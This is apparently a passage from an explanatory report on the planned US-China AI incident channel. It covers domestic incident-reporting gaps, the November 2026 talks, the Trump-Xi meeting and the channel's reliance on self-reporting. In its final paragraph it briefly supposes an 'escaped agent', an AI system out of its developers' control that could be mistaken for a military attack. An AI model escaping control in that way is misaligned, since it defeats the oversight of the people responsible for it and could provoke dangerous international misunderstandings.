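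In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington could be unable to warn Beijing about an incident because the developer had not yet reported it to Washington. California's and New York's laws define incidents too narrowly to fill this gap.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements a week later still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

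Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not published its own account by the next day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the leaders' unwritten understanding on military AI or which operations it covers. By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

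The channel would rely entirely on self-reporting. It should work best for accidents that the sender wants to explain, such as an escaped agent that the other country might mistake for a military attack. Both governments then want the message to get through quickly, and the receiver may be able to check it against its own network records. A government that had ordered an attack, or that wanted to hide its newest model's capabilities, could say nothing. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but expects its survival to depend on how the two countries protect the sensitive information they exchange.
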